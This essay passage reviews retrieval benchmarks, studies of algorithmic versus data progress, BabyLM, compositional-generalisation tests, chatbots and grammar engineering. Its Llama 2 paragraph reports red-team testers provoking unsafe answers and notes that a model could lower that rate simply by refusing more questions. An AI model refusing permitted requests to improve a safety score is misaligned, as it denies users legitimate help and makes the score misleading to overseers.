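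No user will ask for all these sets, so the theorem alone doesn't show that real searches fail. Weller and colleagues built a simple test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents that list what invented people like, and 1,000 queries such as "Who likes apples?", each with two right answers. The best dense retrievers struggled to find 20 percent of the right documents within their first 100 results, while BM25's score was almost perfect. Training a retriever on similar examples hardly helped, which suggests that unfamiliar text was not the main problem.

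The test suited BM25 because the documents repeat the query's key word exactly. The researchers had also used BM25's failures to find and remove overlapping items from their list. When they replaced the items in a smaller version of the test with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89 percent and Qwen3's by 39 percent. BM25 then did worse than most of the dense retrievers.

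The theorem doesn't fully explain the dense retrievers' failure either. Vectors with only 12 dimensions can solve the smaller, 46-document version if a program fits them directly to the answers. Real retrievers with thousands of dimensions still failed on it, so they were not using the space they had. BM25 succeeded because its design effectively gives each word its own dimension. A first draft of the formula from the 1970s would probably also have solved LIMIT, so years of refinement contributed little to that success.

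A more practical difficulty is that many companies search documents that closely resemble each other. In *RARE*, Cho and Lee (2026) built tests from company reports, laws and patents, with Wikipedia articles for comparison. Answering a question can require up to four separate facts. The table shows the average share of the required passages that each system found in its first ten results.

| System | Wikipedia | Company reports | Patents | Laws |
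|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 64.6% | 59.9% | 76.4% | 49.1% |
| OpenAI's large retriever | 92.8% | 67.7% | 82.0% | 61.2% |

OpenAI's retriever was more accurate than BM25 on every text, but its lead shrank from 28 points on Wikipedia to between 6 and 12 on the others. When hundreds of passages have nearly the same meaning, their vectors lie close together, and an exact number or name may distinguish the right one. BM25 was the more robust system in the sense that its accuracy dropped less. Cho and Lee had used the same OpenAI model to find passages that state the same fact, which might have favoured it slightly.

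### A fairer test for BM25 in code search

Programmers and AI agents often need to find the file in a software project that a change will affect. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 dense retrievers and BM25 on this task. ("Grep" is an old command that finds exact strings in files.) Their main set had 1,265 descriptions of changes to ten Python projects. Some were edited problem statements, and others were the raw text programmers wrote when submitting a change.

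Earlier comparisons often cut files into short pieces for both dense retrievers and BM25. Dense retrievers need this because they can't process long files in full, but BM25 works better on whole files. On the edited statements, the study's standard dense retriever led BM25 by 12.1 points when both used short pieces, but by only 3.4 when BM25 searched whole files. None of the 13 dense retrievers was significantly better than BM25 on whole files. Counting test files that the programmer had edited as right answers too increased the lead from 3.4 to 16.5 points, because dense retrievers ranked test files first more often.

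On the raw descriptions, the dense retriever kept a lead of 5.9 to 12.5 points. These texts often describe a problem without naming the functions or variables involved. Xue and colleagues therefore had an LLM read each description and guess identifiers, file names and error messages that might occur in the code. They added the guesses to the query and ran BM25 again:

| Descriptions | Dense retriever | BM25 | BM25 with guessed words |
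|---|---|---|---|
| Edited statements | 53.2 | 49.8 | 61.3 |
| Raw text, 2022 | 57.2 | 44.7 | 63.5 |
| Raw text, 2023 | 54.4 | 45.5 | 60.3 |
| Raw text, 2026 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 65.1 |

BM25 was now ahead in every group, though only the lead on edited statements was statistically significant. The dense retriever gained much less from the same additions. The LLM may have memorized these well-known projects during training, but BM25 also caught up when tested on changes submitted after the LLM's release.

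BM25's formula didn't change. Its results improved because the researchers searched whole files and because a model trained on massive data supplied the missing words. They had chosen whole files after looking at results on the same queries, so the comparison may slightly favor BM25. They also tried to predict which system would do better on a given query, but every method failed. Merging the two ranked lists worked better than either system alone, including on 539 queries they had set aside for a single final test.

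## Whether progress came from data or from algorithms

The results of the retrievers that overtook BM25 don't show whether better algorithms or more data made the difference. Researchers who study the training of language models have tried to separate the two effects. They can give two algorithms the same text and the same compute and see which has the lower error. Or they can ask how much less compute a newer algorithm needs for the same error:

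efficiency gain = compute the old algorithm needs / compute the new algorithm needs

"Algorithm" here means the design of the network together with the way developers train it.

A single number can describe the gain from a better algorithm only if that gain is the same at every scale. Suppose two algorithms both have an error of 4 after one unit of compute, not counting error that no model can avoid. The old algorithm halves its error with every hundredfold increase in compute, and the new one does so with every tenfold increase.

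| Error | Compute, old algorithm | Compute, new algorithm | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A researcher with one unit of compute would see no difference between the old algorithm and the new one. A developer who adopted the new algorithm and then only bought more computers would see the gain rise to 1,000, although nobody had improved the algorithm.

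### Taking a transformer apart

In 2024 Anson Ho and others used records of several hundred language models to estimate that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions were responsible. They trained a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters on web text. Then they swapped one modern component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

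| Component | What it does | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the network's internal numbers in a manageable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Decides how far to adjust each parameter | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Represents the order of the words | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | Transforms the numbers inside a layer | 1.17 |
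| Newer learning-rate schedule | Reduces the size of the adjustments during training | less than 1.05 |

When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes together, leaving the optimizer alone, the combined gain was only 1.33, while the product of their separate gains was 3.55. They compare reversing a single change to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would do worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so testing parts one by one exaggerates what each contributed.

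Moving from an LSTM, the older design, to the modern transformer produced a total gain of 7.9-fold, while multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7-fold. These totals are rough, since another way of analyzing the same training runs gives 5.9-fold. Even with generous allowances for inventions they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a gain of only about 76-fold for small models, far below 22,000-fold.

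### From small models to large ones

They then trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters. According to their fitted curves, ten times more compute lowers the avoidable part of the loss by 14 percent for an LSTM, between 18 and 19 percent for a transformer with the older components, and 19 percent for a modern transformer. So the switch to transformers made the loss fall faster with added compute, while the later refinements hardly changed the rate. The transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grew from a factor of 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 to a factor of 29 at a loss of 4.4.

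Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the level the trend for notable models had reached in 2023. Because gains multiply, the table gives each one's share on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and training text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
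| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published a formula implying that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but the training text only 1.9 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that this was mistaken and that the text should grow about as fast as the model. This rebalancing counts as algorithmic progress, but it consisted of training smaller models on more text, so data and algorithms are hard to separate even here.

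The main lesson for the claim about long refinement is that most of the measured gain came from replacing a method, and little from refining one. An engineer who had spent those years improving LSTMs would probably have done better to switch methods.

The 72 percent shouldn't be taken too literally, mainly because it relies on extrapolation. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post by Ho for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, objects that the curves extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the total gain would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 if the difference between the two slopes were 25 percent smaller or larger. The two large changes would still account for most of the gain.

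The LSTM may also have been refined less than the transformer. Researchers spent years working out how best to enlarge transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on enlarging LSTMs. They took most of their settings from the study by Melis and colleagues, who had tuned LSTMs thoroughly on much smaller collections of text. One of those settings was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to prevent overfitting. Dropout had helped on the smaller collections, but it raised a test model's loss from 5.9 to 6.5 when there was more data.

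Measuring progress by compute saved also leaves out some of the benefits of refinement. Better normalization saves a moderate amount of compute, but it also makes training more stable, which reduces the risk that a large run will break down halfway and be wasted.

### A yearly rate

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, approached the question from the other end, starting with finished models and their test results. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model, and related it to compute:

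capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute, and b is the quality of the training recipe. They estimated k within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models of one generation differ in size but share a recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

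e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The factor is very uncertain. It is 4 with the k of Llama 2 and 20 with that of Llama 3.1, and the full range runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best recipes instead of the most capable ones, they got a factor of 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

Gundlach and colleagues' total of 3,360 comes to a factor of about 2.1 a year between 2012 and 2023. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Ho and colleagues, for lack of data, assume the gain is the same at every scale. The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) explains how this assumption can mislead. If developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only built larger ones, estimates made this way would show progress every year even though the algorithm had stayed the same. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example, in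 which one series of models improves by 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs but not at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

This objection was strong against the estimate of 22,000, which reached back to 2012. It is weaker here because Ho and colleagues compared models such as Llama, Claude and GPT-5, which came long after the switch. Something else must have improved quickly, and the obvious candidate is the training text, since Ho and colleagues count the data as part of a "recipe".

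### Better data under another name

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as the improvement left after accounting for compute, so it includes gains from better text. He made exceptions for some advances, including newer optimizers and methods for training models by trial and error. But he thought that even trial-and-error training had started to work partly because better data had produced models that succeed often enough to learn from their successes.

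Ho largely came to accept this view. In the newsletter he calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer and cites DistilBERT, a small model that learned from BERT's output. It kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities and took about 3 percent as much compute to train. That figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT, so it overstates the gain. Ho is still not sure that data explains everything, because some studies leave out models like DistilBERT and still find fast progress.

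The blog post tries to separate the causes of one real drop in training cost. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and seven years later a program called nanochat matched its scores for $73. The post suggests that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better data by 8, better algorithms by 5, and more efficient use of the chips by 2.5, for a combined factor of 600. These factors are guesses, chosen to multiply to the right total, by someone who says he has never trained an LLM.

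Dwarkesh Patel and Han describe an experiment in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published model recipe and a public collection of training text. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ operations each, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave an efficiency gain of 12.0, and the same change in recipe gave 3.7.

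The two gains overlap. Multiplying them would give a factor of 44, but Patel and Han measured a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, when they combined the newest recipe with the newest text. An older study that Gundlach and colleagues cite also found smaller differences between collections, with most web datasets within a factor of three of each other. Patel and Han add that selecting text carefully may matter less for large models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text.

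Patel and Han's experiment gives little support to the view that progress came from sheer quantity of data. At 10¹⁹ operations, with the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a model processes roughly 6 billion tokens. The 2019 collection already had about 9 billion, so the later collections gave better results because engineers had filtered them better, not because they were larger. One such filter is a classifier trained to recognise text that improves a model's scores. Engineers develop these filters by trying one, looking at the results and changing it, which is refinement applied to the data instead of the program.

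None of these studies measured robustness. Gundlach and colleagues measured prediction error on text from the same collection as the training text, and the others used benchmark scores. The difference could matter a good deal. In Patel and Han's experiment, training on the Pile gave worse results than training on the 2019 text. The Pile mixes 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, patents and program code, and Patel and Han think that little of this helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Such varied text may well make a model more robust on medical or legal documents, as variety seems to have done for RoBERTa and CLIP, even though it led to lower benchmark scores here.

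### The same amount of text for everyone

The BabyLM competitions fix the amount of data and let entrants choose the algorithm. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first competition, held in 2023. Entrants in its two main tracks trained models on the same 100 million words, or a tenth of them, from sources such as conversations, subtitles and children's books. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. The overall score below combines tests of grammar (50 percent), language understanding (30 percent) and a test called MSGS (20 percent).

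| Model | Training text | Overall score | MSGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' best baseline | 10 million words | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| ELC-BERT (winner) | 10 million words | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Organisers' best baseline | 100 million words | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| ELC-BERT (winner) | 100 million words | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 0.71 | 0.26 |

ELC-BERT did better with 10 million words than the baseline did with 100 million, the reverse of what Norvig used to tell his audiences. It is also a product of refinement, since its design combines several recent improvements to the transformer. Small improvements may reduce the need for data more than the need for compute. But the organisers trained their baselines with simple default settings, so some of ELC-BERT's lead reflects the baselines' lack of tuning.

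MSGS is the closest thing to a robustness test in the competition. A model first learns to sort sentences in which two features always occur together. Sentences like "The big dog barked", with both "the" and an adjective, go in one group, and sentences like "A dog barked", with neither, go in the other. Then the model has to sort sentences with only one of the features, like "A big dog barked" and "The dog barked". A score of 1 means the model always sorts by the grammatical feature, the adjective, and −1 means it always sorts by the superficial one, "the".

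Despite its enormous training text, Llama 2 scored lower than ELC-BERT on this measure, and the difference accounts for all of ELC-BERT's lead in the overall score. Other entries within the 100-million-word limit ranged from −0.02 to 0.58, so the training method can strongly affect which cues a model prefers. But the test sentences are artificial, and Warstadt and colleagues removed every example containing a word that occurs fewer than twice in the 10-million-word collection. The test therefore hardly covered unfamiliar words, which cause much of the trouble when a parser moves to a new domain.

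In the second competition, teams could choose their own text within the same limits. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winner, GPT-BERT, averaged 75.7 with 100 million words, compared with 64.8 for a baseline built on the previous winner's design. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. Across all entries, new training objectives were associated with scores 4.5 points higher, specially built training sets with scores 4.8 points higher, and new network designs with scores 3.5 points higher. Entries that built in knowledge about language scored 7.3 points lower. This suggests that hand-written knowledge didn't help, though the teams may also have differed in skill and resources.

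One of the better entries was a recurrent network, a relative of the LSTM, that scored about as well as many transformers. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage is modest at small scale. No entry scored above 58.4 percent on a test of everyday knowledge, where guessing gives 50 percent. A better algorithm can get more out of a text but can't learn facts the text leaves out, which may explain the low scores.

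A loophole in the competition let teams train on the same text as often as they liked. Mueller and colleagues found that entries with more compute scored higher, so some of the apparent progress in algorithms came from extra computing. From 2025 the organisers limited the number of passes, usually to ten. They did so because children don't hear their input over and over and because well-funded groups had an unfair advantage, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). Compute is still unlimited, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out. Even so, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that changes to network design and training procedure were the most effective, and that compute no longer fully explained the scores.

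### Refinement since 2017

The transformer, introduced in 2017, is now nearly as old as Alpino was when Plank and van Noord tested it, and engineers have been correcting it all that time. For example, the original design needed so much memory for long texts that training on them was impractical. A change in 2019 solved the memory problem but made the models somewhat worse, and later versions recovered most of the lost quality. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rates this work as very important but can't quantify it.

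Years of use don't guarantee such attention. Warstadt and colleagues mention BERT's training procedure, which hides a share of the words for the model to guess. That share was apparently a poor choice for years, although hundreds or even thousands of papers used the procedure.

Developers also correct LLMs after pretraining, which the efficiency studies mostly leave out. For Llama 2, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Meta (2023) collected people's preferences between pairs of answers in weekly batches and used them to train five successive versions of the chat model. Such an LLM has had both massive data and repeated rounds of correction, as Google's Seti had in 2010. Comparing it with an old grammar therefore means comparing two refined systems, one of which has also had far more data.

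Meta's team had testers write prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers, corrected the model and repeated the exercise. For the 7-billion-parameter model, successful prompts fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour. Since the testers kept looking for new prompts, the repairs probably also prevented failures that nobody had yet observed. However, a model can lower this rate by refusing more questions, and the rate doesn't measure how accurately the model handles unfamiliar language.

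## Flexibility: new tasks and new combinations

A system's flexibility is how many new kinds of input and task it can take on, and how many examples or how much labour this requires. A telephone program that books train tickets without ever making a mistake, whatever words the caller uses, is robust. It is also inflexible, because it can do nothing for a caller who asks for a hotel. A second program that attempts everything, from hotels to tax questions, is flexible but not robust if some of its answers are wrong and nobody can predict which.

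One way to measure flexibility is to count the tasks and phrasings a system accepts. The English Resource Grammar scores lower on this measure because it produces no analysis for some sentences. A program that attempts everything would get a perfect score, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

A second measure is the time it takes to add a task. Suppose a rule writer needs 200 hours to add hotel bookings to the train program. A trained system might need 600 labelled examples, which take 20 hours at two minutes each. An LLM might need only an hour's work on a prompt, although someone still has to check how often its answers are right.

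The third measure is compositional generalisation, the correct handling of new combinations of known parts. A thousand nouns and a thousand verbs can form a billion sentences like "The dog chased the cat" (1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000), and no training set contains them all. A hand-written grammar covers them with one rule, while a data-driven system has to infer the pattern from its training sentences.

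### Learning to jump twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether neural networks infer such patterns. Their test, SCAN, has 20,910 commands made from 13 English words, each paired with a sequence of actions. For example:

jump opposite left and walk thrice → LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK

"Opposite left" means two left turns before the action, and "thrice" repeats an action three times. Someone who knows these rules can carry out any command, even one with a new verb. Lake and Baroni trained 180 variants of recurrent networks, including LSTMs, without pretraining. They counted an answer as right only if the whole sequence was correct.

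| Test commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands with longer action sequences than in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "turn left", which occurred only alone in training | 90.3% |
| Combinations with "jump", which occurred only alone in training | 1.2% |

The networks needed few examples when the training commands were chosen at random. After training on 4 percent of the commands, one network got about 93 percent of new ones right. The "jump" test was much harder. The training set contained "jump", "walk", "walk twice" and "run twice", but the networks almost never got "jump twice" right. "Turn left" was easier because the networks had many examples of a left turn inside longer sequences, from commands such as "walk left".

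Adding examples reduced the problem gradually. With 8 different combinations containing "jump" in the training set, accuracy on the others was 38.3 percent. It rose to 77.8 percent with 16 combinations and 88.4 percent with 32.

The same weakness appeared in a small translation experiment. Lake and Baroni added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy", with an invented French translation, to 10,000 ordinary sentence pairs. The network then translated only one of eight sentences like "he is not daxy" correctly. It got all eight right with "tired", which occurred in 80 different constructions in the training text.

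SCAN is a very simple language, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that it does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is a test closer to ordinary English, in which a system turns a sentence into a formula for its meaning. The training sentences leave 21 kinds of gap. For example, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject in training, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", but the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". LSTMs and transformers trained from scratch got 96 to 99 percent of ordinary test sentences right, but only 16 to 35 percent of those that filled the gaps.

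Kim and Linzen point out that rule-based systems generalise in this way by design. However, the researchers generated all the sentences from their own grammar, so a rule-based system with the same grammar would have no coverage gaps on the test. Their sentence types account for an estimated 70 to 80 percent of naturally occurring English sentences, and a grammar for real text also has to cover the rest.

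The total score also combines two kinds of gap that *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) distinguishes. Lexical generalisation amounts to putting a word into a familiar template, while structural generalisation requires a new sentence structure. Only three of the 21 gaps are structural. In one of them, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training, but the test uses them as subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned". A system that handled every lexical gap and no structural one would score 18/21, or 86 percent.

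### Specialised designs and larger models

SCAN inspired several network designs intended to improve compositional generalisation. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee and colleagues, 2020) compared such designs with Google's pretrained T5 models on SCAN and CFQ, a larger test in which a system turns questions like "Did M0 and M1 direct M2 and M3?" into database queries. The CFQ test questions use the same individual rules as the training questions, with similar frequencies, but combine them as differently as possible.

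| Model | SCAN, "jump" | SCAN, longer sequences | CFQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 0.0% | 14.1% | 14.9% |
| CGPS (specialised) | 98.8% | 20.3% | 7.1% |
| T5, 60 million parameters, no pretraining | 1.4% | 19.4% | 21.4% |
| T5, 60 million parameters | 84.1% | 10.9% | 28.0% |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | 98.3% | 2.0% | 40.9% |

CGPS processes the meanings of individual words separately from the way they combine. This allowed it to solve the "jump" test almost completely, but it did worse than an ordinary LSTM on CFQ. Two other specialised systems, LANE and Synth, scored perfectly on the SCAN tests reported for them, but Furrer and colleagues expected both to need substantial changes before they could handle CFQ. A design made for one kind of combination can therefore be as hard to extend as a set of rules.

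The two small T5 models share a design, so the difference between them isolates the effect of pretraining. Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining gives similar words similar representations, which would let the model treat "jump" like "walk". Pretraining also helped on CFQ, but it lowered accuracy on longer sequences, where the largest T5 scored lowest.

Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, studied model size in more detail. They compared three ways of applying a pretrained model to a task. Fine-tuning adjusts all the model's parameters on the training examples. Prompt tuning keeps the parameters fixed and trains only a short list of vectors placed before each input. In-context learning also keeps them fixed, but puts solved examples in the prompt. The researchers retrieved these examples with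 BM25, which found better ones than a BERT retriever on most tests.

The table shows accuracy on new combinations in COGS, geography questions (averaged over three test sets) and calendar requests such as "create an event with my manager". PaLM is a Google LLM from 2022.

| Method | Model | Parameters | COGS | Geography | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | T5 | 60 million | 88.7% | 68.3% | 58.6% |
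| | T5 | 11 billion | 89.8% | 67.6% | 59.2% |
| Prompt tuning | T5 | 60 million | 66.1% | 55.0% | 0.0% |
| | T5 | 11 billion | 89.5% | 81.2% | 23.6% |
| In-context learning | PaLM | 8 billion | 32.1% | 42.5% | 2.5% |
| | PaLM | 540 billion | 58.8% | 63.6% | 11.7% |

Making the fine-tuned T5 about 180 times larger changed its scores by roughly a point. Size helped much more with the other two methods. Even so, PaLM with 540 billion parameters and examples in the prompt did worse on all three tests than the smallest fine-tuned T5. Size did help fine-tuning on CFQ, where the fine-tuned PaLM's average rose from 34 to 53 percent between 8 and 62 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so differences of a point or two mean little.

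The errors suggest why larger fine-tuned models did not improve. When asked "what river flows through m0", the largest T5 produced a query for rivers located in m0. In the training queries, "river" was followed by the symbol for "located in" 51 times and by the one for "flows through" only 4 times. In 72 percent of this model's errors on that test set, the wrong sequence of symbols was more common in training than the right one. The model had learned the frequent combinations and tended to produce them even when a rare one was correct.

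The smallest T5's 88.7 percent on COGS is only about three points above what filling in templates would achieve, and Qiu and colleagues report that fine-tuned models had most trouble with deeply nested phrases. They had also rewritten the formulas in a simpler notation, which raised the scores. *ReCOGS* (2023) found that incidental details of the original notation strongly affect scores, so some of the low scores on COGS reflect trouble with the notation rather than with meaning.

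### Better prompts and more varied training

LLMs soon did far better on these tests when researchers gave them a method. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Denny Zhou and colleagues had an OpenAI model break each SCAN command into shorter commands, then translate them one after another. With 14 examples in the prompts, the model got at least 99 percent right on every SCAN test, including the one with longer sequences. With an ordinary step-by-step prompt, it got only 16 percent right on that test. Andrew Drozdov and colleagues extended the method in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), and their version got about 95 percent right on CFQ using 1 percent of its training data.

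The low scores of 2020 and 2022 therefore don't show a permanent limit of models trained on massive data. But people had worked out how to divide the sentences and put that knowledge into the prompts. In SCAN, the model also wrote repeated actions in a short notation that a separate program expanded. This hand-written knowledge was small compared with a grammar, but it made a very large difference.

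Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether scale is enough. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Florian Redhardt and colleagues trained standard networks on artificial tasks built from shared components. With more data and larger networks, the networks learned to handle new combinations, provided the training tasks covered the possible combinations well enough. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* tested image models on unseen combinations of familiar concepts, such as a known shape in a known colour. Accuracy fell by 27 to 95 percent, and more images of the same combinations were not enough to prevent this. Increasing the variety of concepts helped even when the number of images stayed the same.

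The first study's condition largely resolves the disagreement, because both results depend on how varied the training examples are, as in the SCAN experiment with added "jump" commands. But neither 2025 study used ordinary language, so they are better evidence of how networks learn than of how well current LLMs handle new sentences.

### Mitsuku and Meena

Conversation tests flexibility more severely than database queries do because a user can bring up any subject. The chatbot Mitsuku, which Steve Worswick began developing in 2005, matches what a user types against hand-written patterns and returns a reply attached to the matching pattern. Worswick read its conversations and wrote better replies where it had failed, so Mitsuku is one of the clearest examples of long refinement. It won the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for humanlike chatbots, five times.

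Mitsuku's rules can also handle some new combinations. If someone asks whether they can eat a house, a rule looks up what a house is made of, finds "brick" and answers no. The same rule works for any object in the database.

In January 2020 Daniel Adiwardana and colleagues at Google presented Meena, a neural network with 2.6 billion parameters, in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*. They had trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. To compare chatbots, they had people judge whether each reply made sense in context and whether it was specific to that context:

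SSA = (share of sensible replies + share of specific replies) / 2

The second question matters because vague replies are usually sensible. In a related test, a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70 percent of the time but was never specific.

| Speaker | SSA |
|---|---|
| People | 86% |
| Meena, final version | 79% |
| Meena, basic version | 72% |
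| Mitsuku | 56% |

Meena's lead was already large before its developers adjusted how it chose replies. Those adjustments, which included a hand-written rule against repetition, and other changes together added 7 points. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of massive data and the neural design, since nobody could have trained Mitsuku's rules on the same conversations.

Pandorabots, the company that runs Mitsuku, objected that technology firms were judging their own chatbots by their own measures, and that the public could not try Meena. Later in 2020 it staged a public contest between Mitsuku, by then called Kuki, and Facebook's BlenderBot, which was available. Kuki won most of the audience's votes. Pandorabots organised the contest, so it was no more independent than Google's test. Viewers may also have voted for the more entertaining chatbot rather than the one that handled more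 subjects.

LLMs have since done much better in conversation tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then decide which was the person. The judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73 percent of the time when its prompt described a humanlike character to play, and 36 percent of the time without that description. They chose ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time, and GPT-4o, without a character, 21 percent of the time.

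ELIZA seemed human about as often as GPT-4o in five-minute tests, even though GPT-4o can answer a question about history or help someone plan a trip and ELIZA can't. Such tests measure how convincing a system is in small talk rather than its flexibility, which concerns how many kinds of requests it can handle.

### Commands for a robot

A robot needs to understand a narrower range of language than a chatbot, but a misunderstanding can cause damage. *Precise Robot Command Understanding Using Grammar-Constrained Large Language Models* (Huo, Gnanasambandam and Zhang, 2026) compares four systems that turn a sentence into an action and its details. For example, "Bring the book to the kitchen" should become the action "Bringing", with "book" as the object and "kitchen" as the goal.

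One system was a hand-written grammar. Two others used Llama 3, a Meta LLM with 8 billion parameters, and one of these was fine-tuned on about 590 labelled commands. In the hybrid, the fine-tuned LLM interpreted the command first. A set of rules then replaced synonyms with standard names and checked the result against the permitted actions. If the result was invalid, the system sent the error message to the LLM, which tried again.

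The test had only 66 commands, so the study's percentages are easier to judge as counts:

| System | Valid structure | Completely right | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM without fine-tuning | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Hand-written grammar | 47 | 14 | 42.6% |
| Fine-tuned LLM | 49 | 24 | 72.3% |
| Hybrid | 50 | 32 | 88.1% |

The study labels the first column of results "Success Output", but an output counts as a success if its structure is valid, even if the action or the object is wrong. The two successes of the LLM without fine-tuning had nothing in common with the right answers. "Completely right" means that the action and all its details match the reference. Similarity gives partial credit:

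similarity = items in both the output and the reference / items in either

The hybrid's reported average similarity can't count its 16 failures as zeros, because it is above 75.8 percent, the highest average possible if they were counted that way. If the other systems' averages also leave out failures, counting failures as zeros gives about 67 percent for the hybrid, 54 percent for the fine-tuned LLM and 30 percent for the grammar. The systems' ranking stays the same, but the hybrid looks much less reliable.

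The hybrid's main advantage over the fine-tuned LLM was eight more completely correct answers, perhaps because its rules turned near misses into the standard names. Huo and colleagues emphasise its better command validity, but it produced a valid structure for only one more command than the LLM. When it failed, it returned an empty list of actions, so a robot would do nothing. But 18 of its 50 valid outputs differed from the reference, and a grammar that checks only the form of a command can't detect that it names the wrong object.

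The grammar failed on unexpected words, while the fine-tuned LLM sometimes replied conversationally instead of using the required format. The grammar had not been refined over a long period, so its low score is not evidence against the claim. Huo and colleagues also found that rules written for individual sentence structures became less accurate when merged into one grammar, because the merged rules allowed more interpretations. Alpino's developers had a similar problem when they extended their grammar.

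The result for the LLM without fine-tuning is weak evidence about LLMs in general. The model was Llama 3, a small model from 2024, and its prompt described it as a helpful robotics assistant and gave it the command. A newer model given a list of the permitted actions and a few examples would probably do much better, with far fewer than 590 labelled commands.

### LLMs as grammar writers

Hand-built systems would be easier to extend if LLMs could write reliable rules. In *How Useful are LLMs for Grammar Engineering?*, Lam (2026) tested whether they can, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and its smaller open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The models had to write small Cantonese grammars in the notation of ParGram, a project in which linguists develop hand-written grammars of many languages in parallel.

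Each model wrote two grammars for each of 50 sentences, one from the sentence alone and one from its correct grammatical analysis. The prompt included a small English grammar to show the notation. Expert evaluation covered both the individual rules and the analysis that the whole grammar produced. "Good" means the structure was right but some details were wrong.

| Model | Starting point | Accurate rules | Excellent or good analyses | Bad analyses |
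|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Sentence | 72% | 18% | 52% |
| | Correct analysis | 75% | 18% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | Sentence | 84% | 40% | 34% |
| | Correct analysis | 90% | 66% | 8% |

The accuracy of the individual rules overstates the quality of the grammars. Each grammar had about 16 rules, so at 84 percent accuracy a typical one contained two or three faulty rules, and a single fault can spoil the analysis. Correct rules can also fail to work together. In "The farmer's daughter promised to repair the tractor", the grammar has to state that the daughter is the subject of both verbs. GPT-5.4 could write the equation for this but sometimes left it out. For Cantonese passives, neither model managed to write the equations that link the two parts of the sentence.

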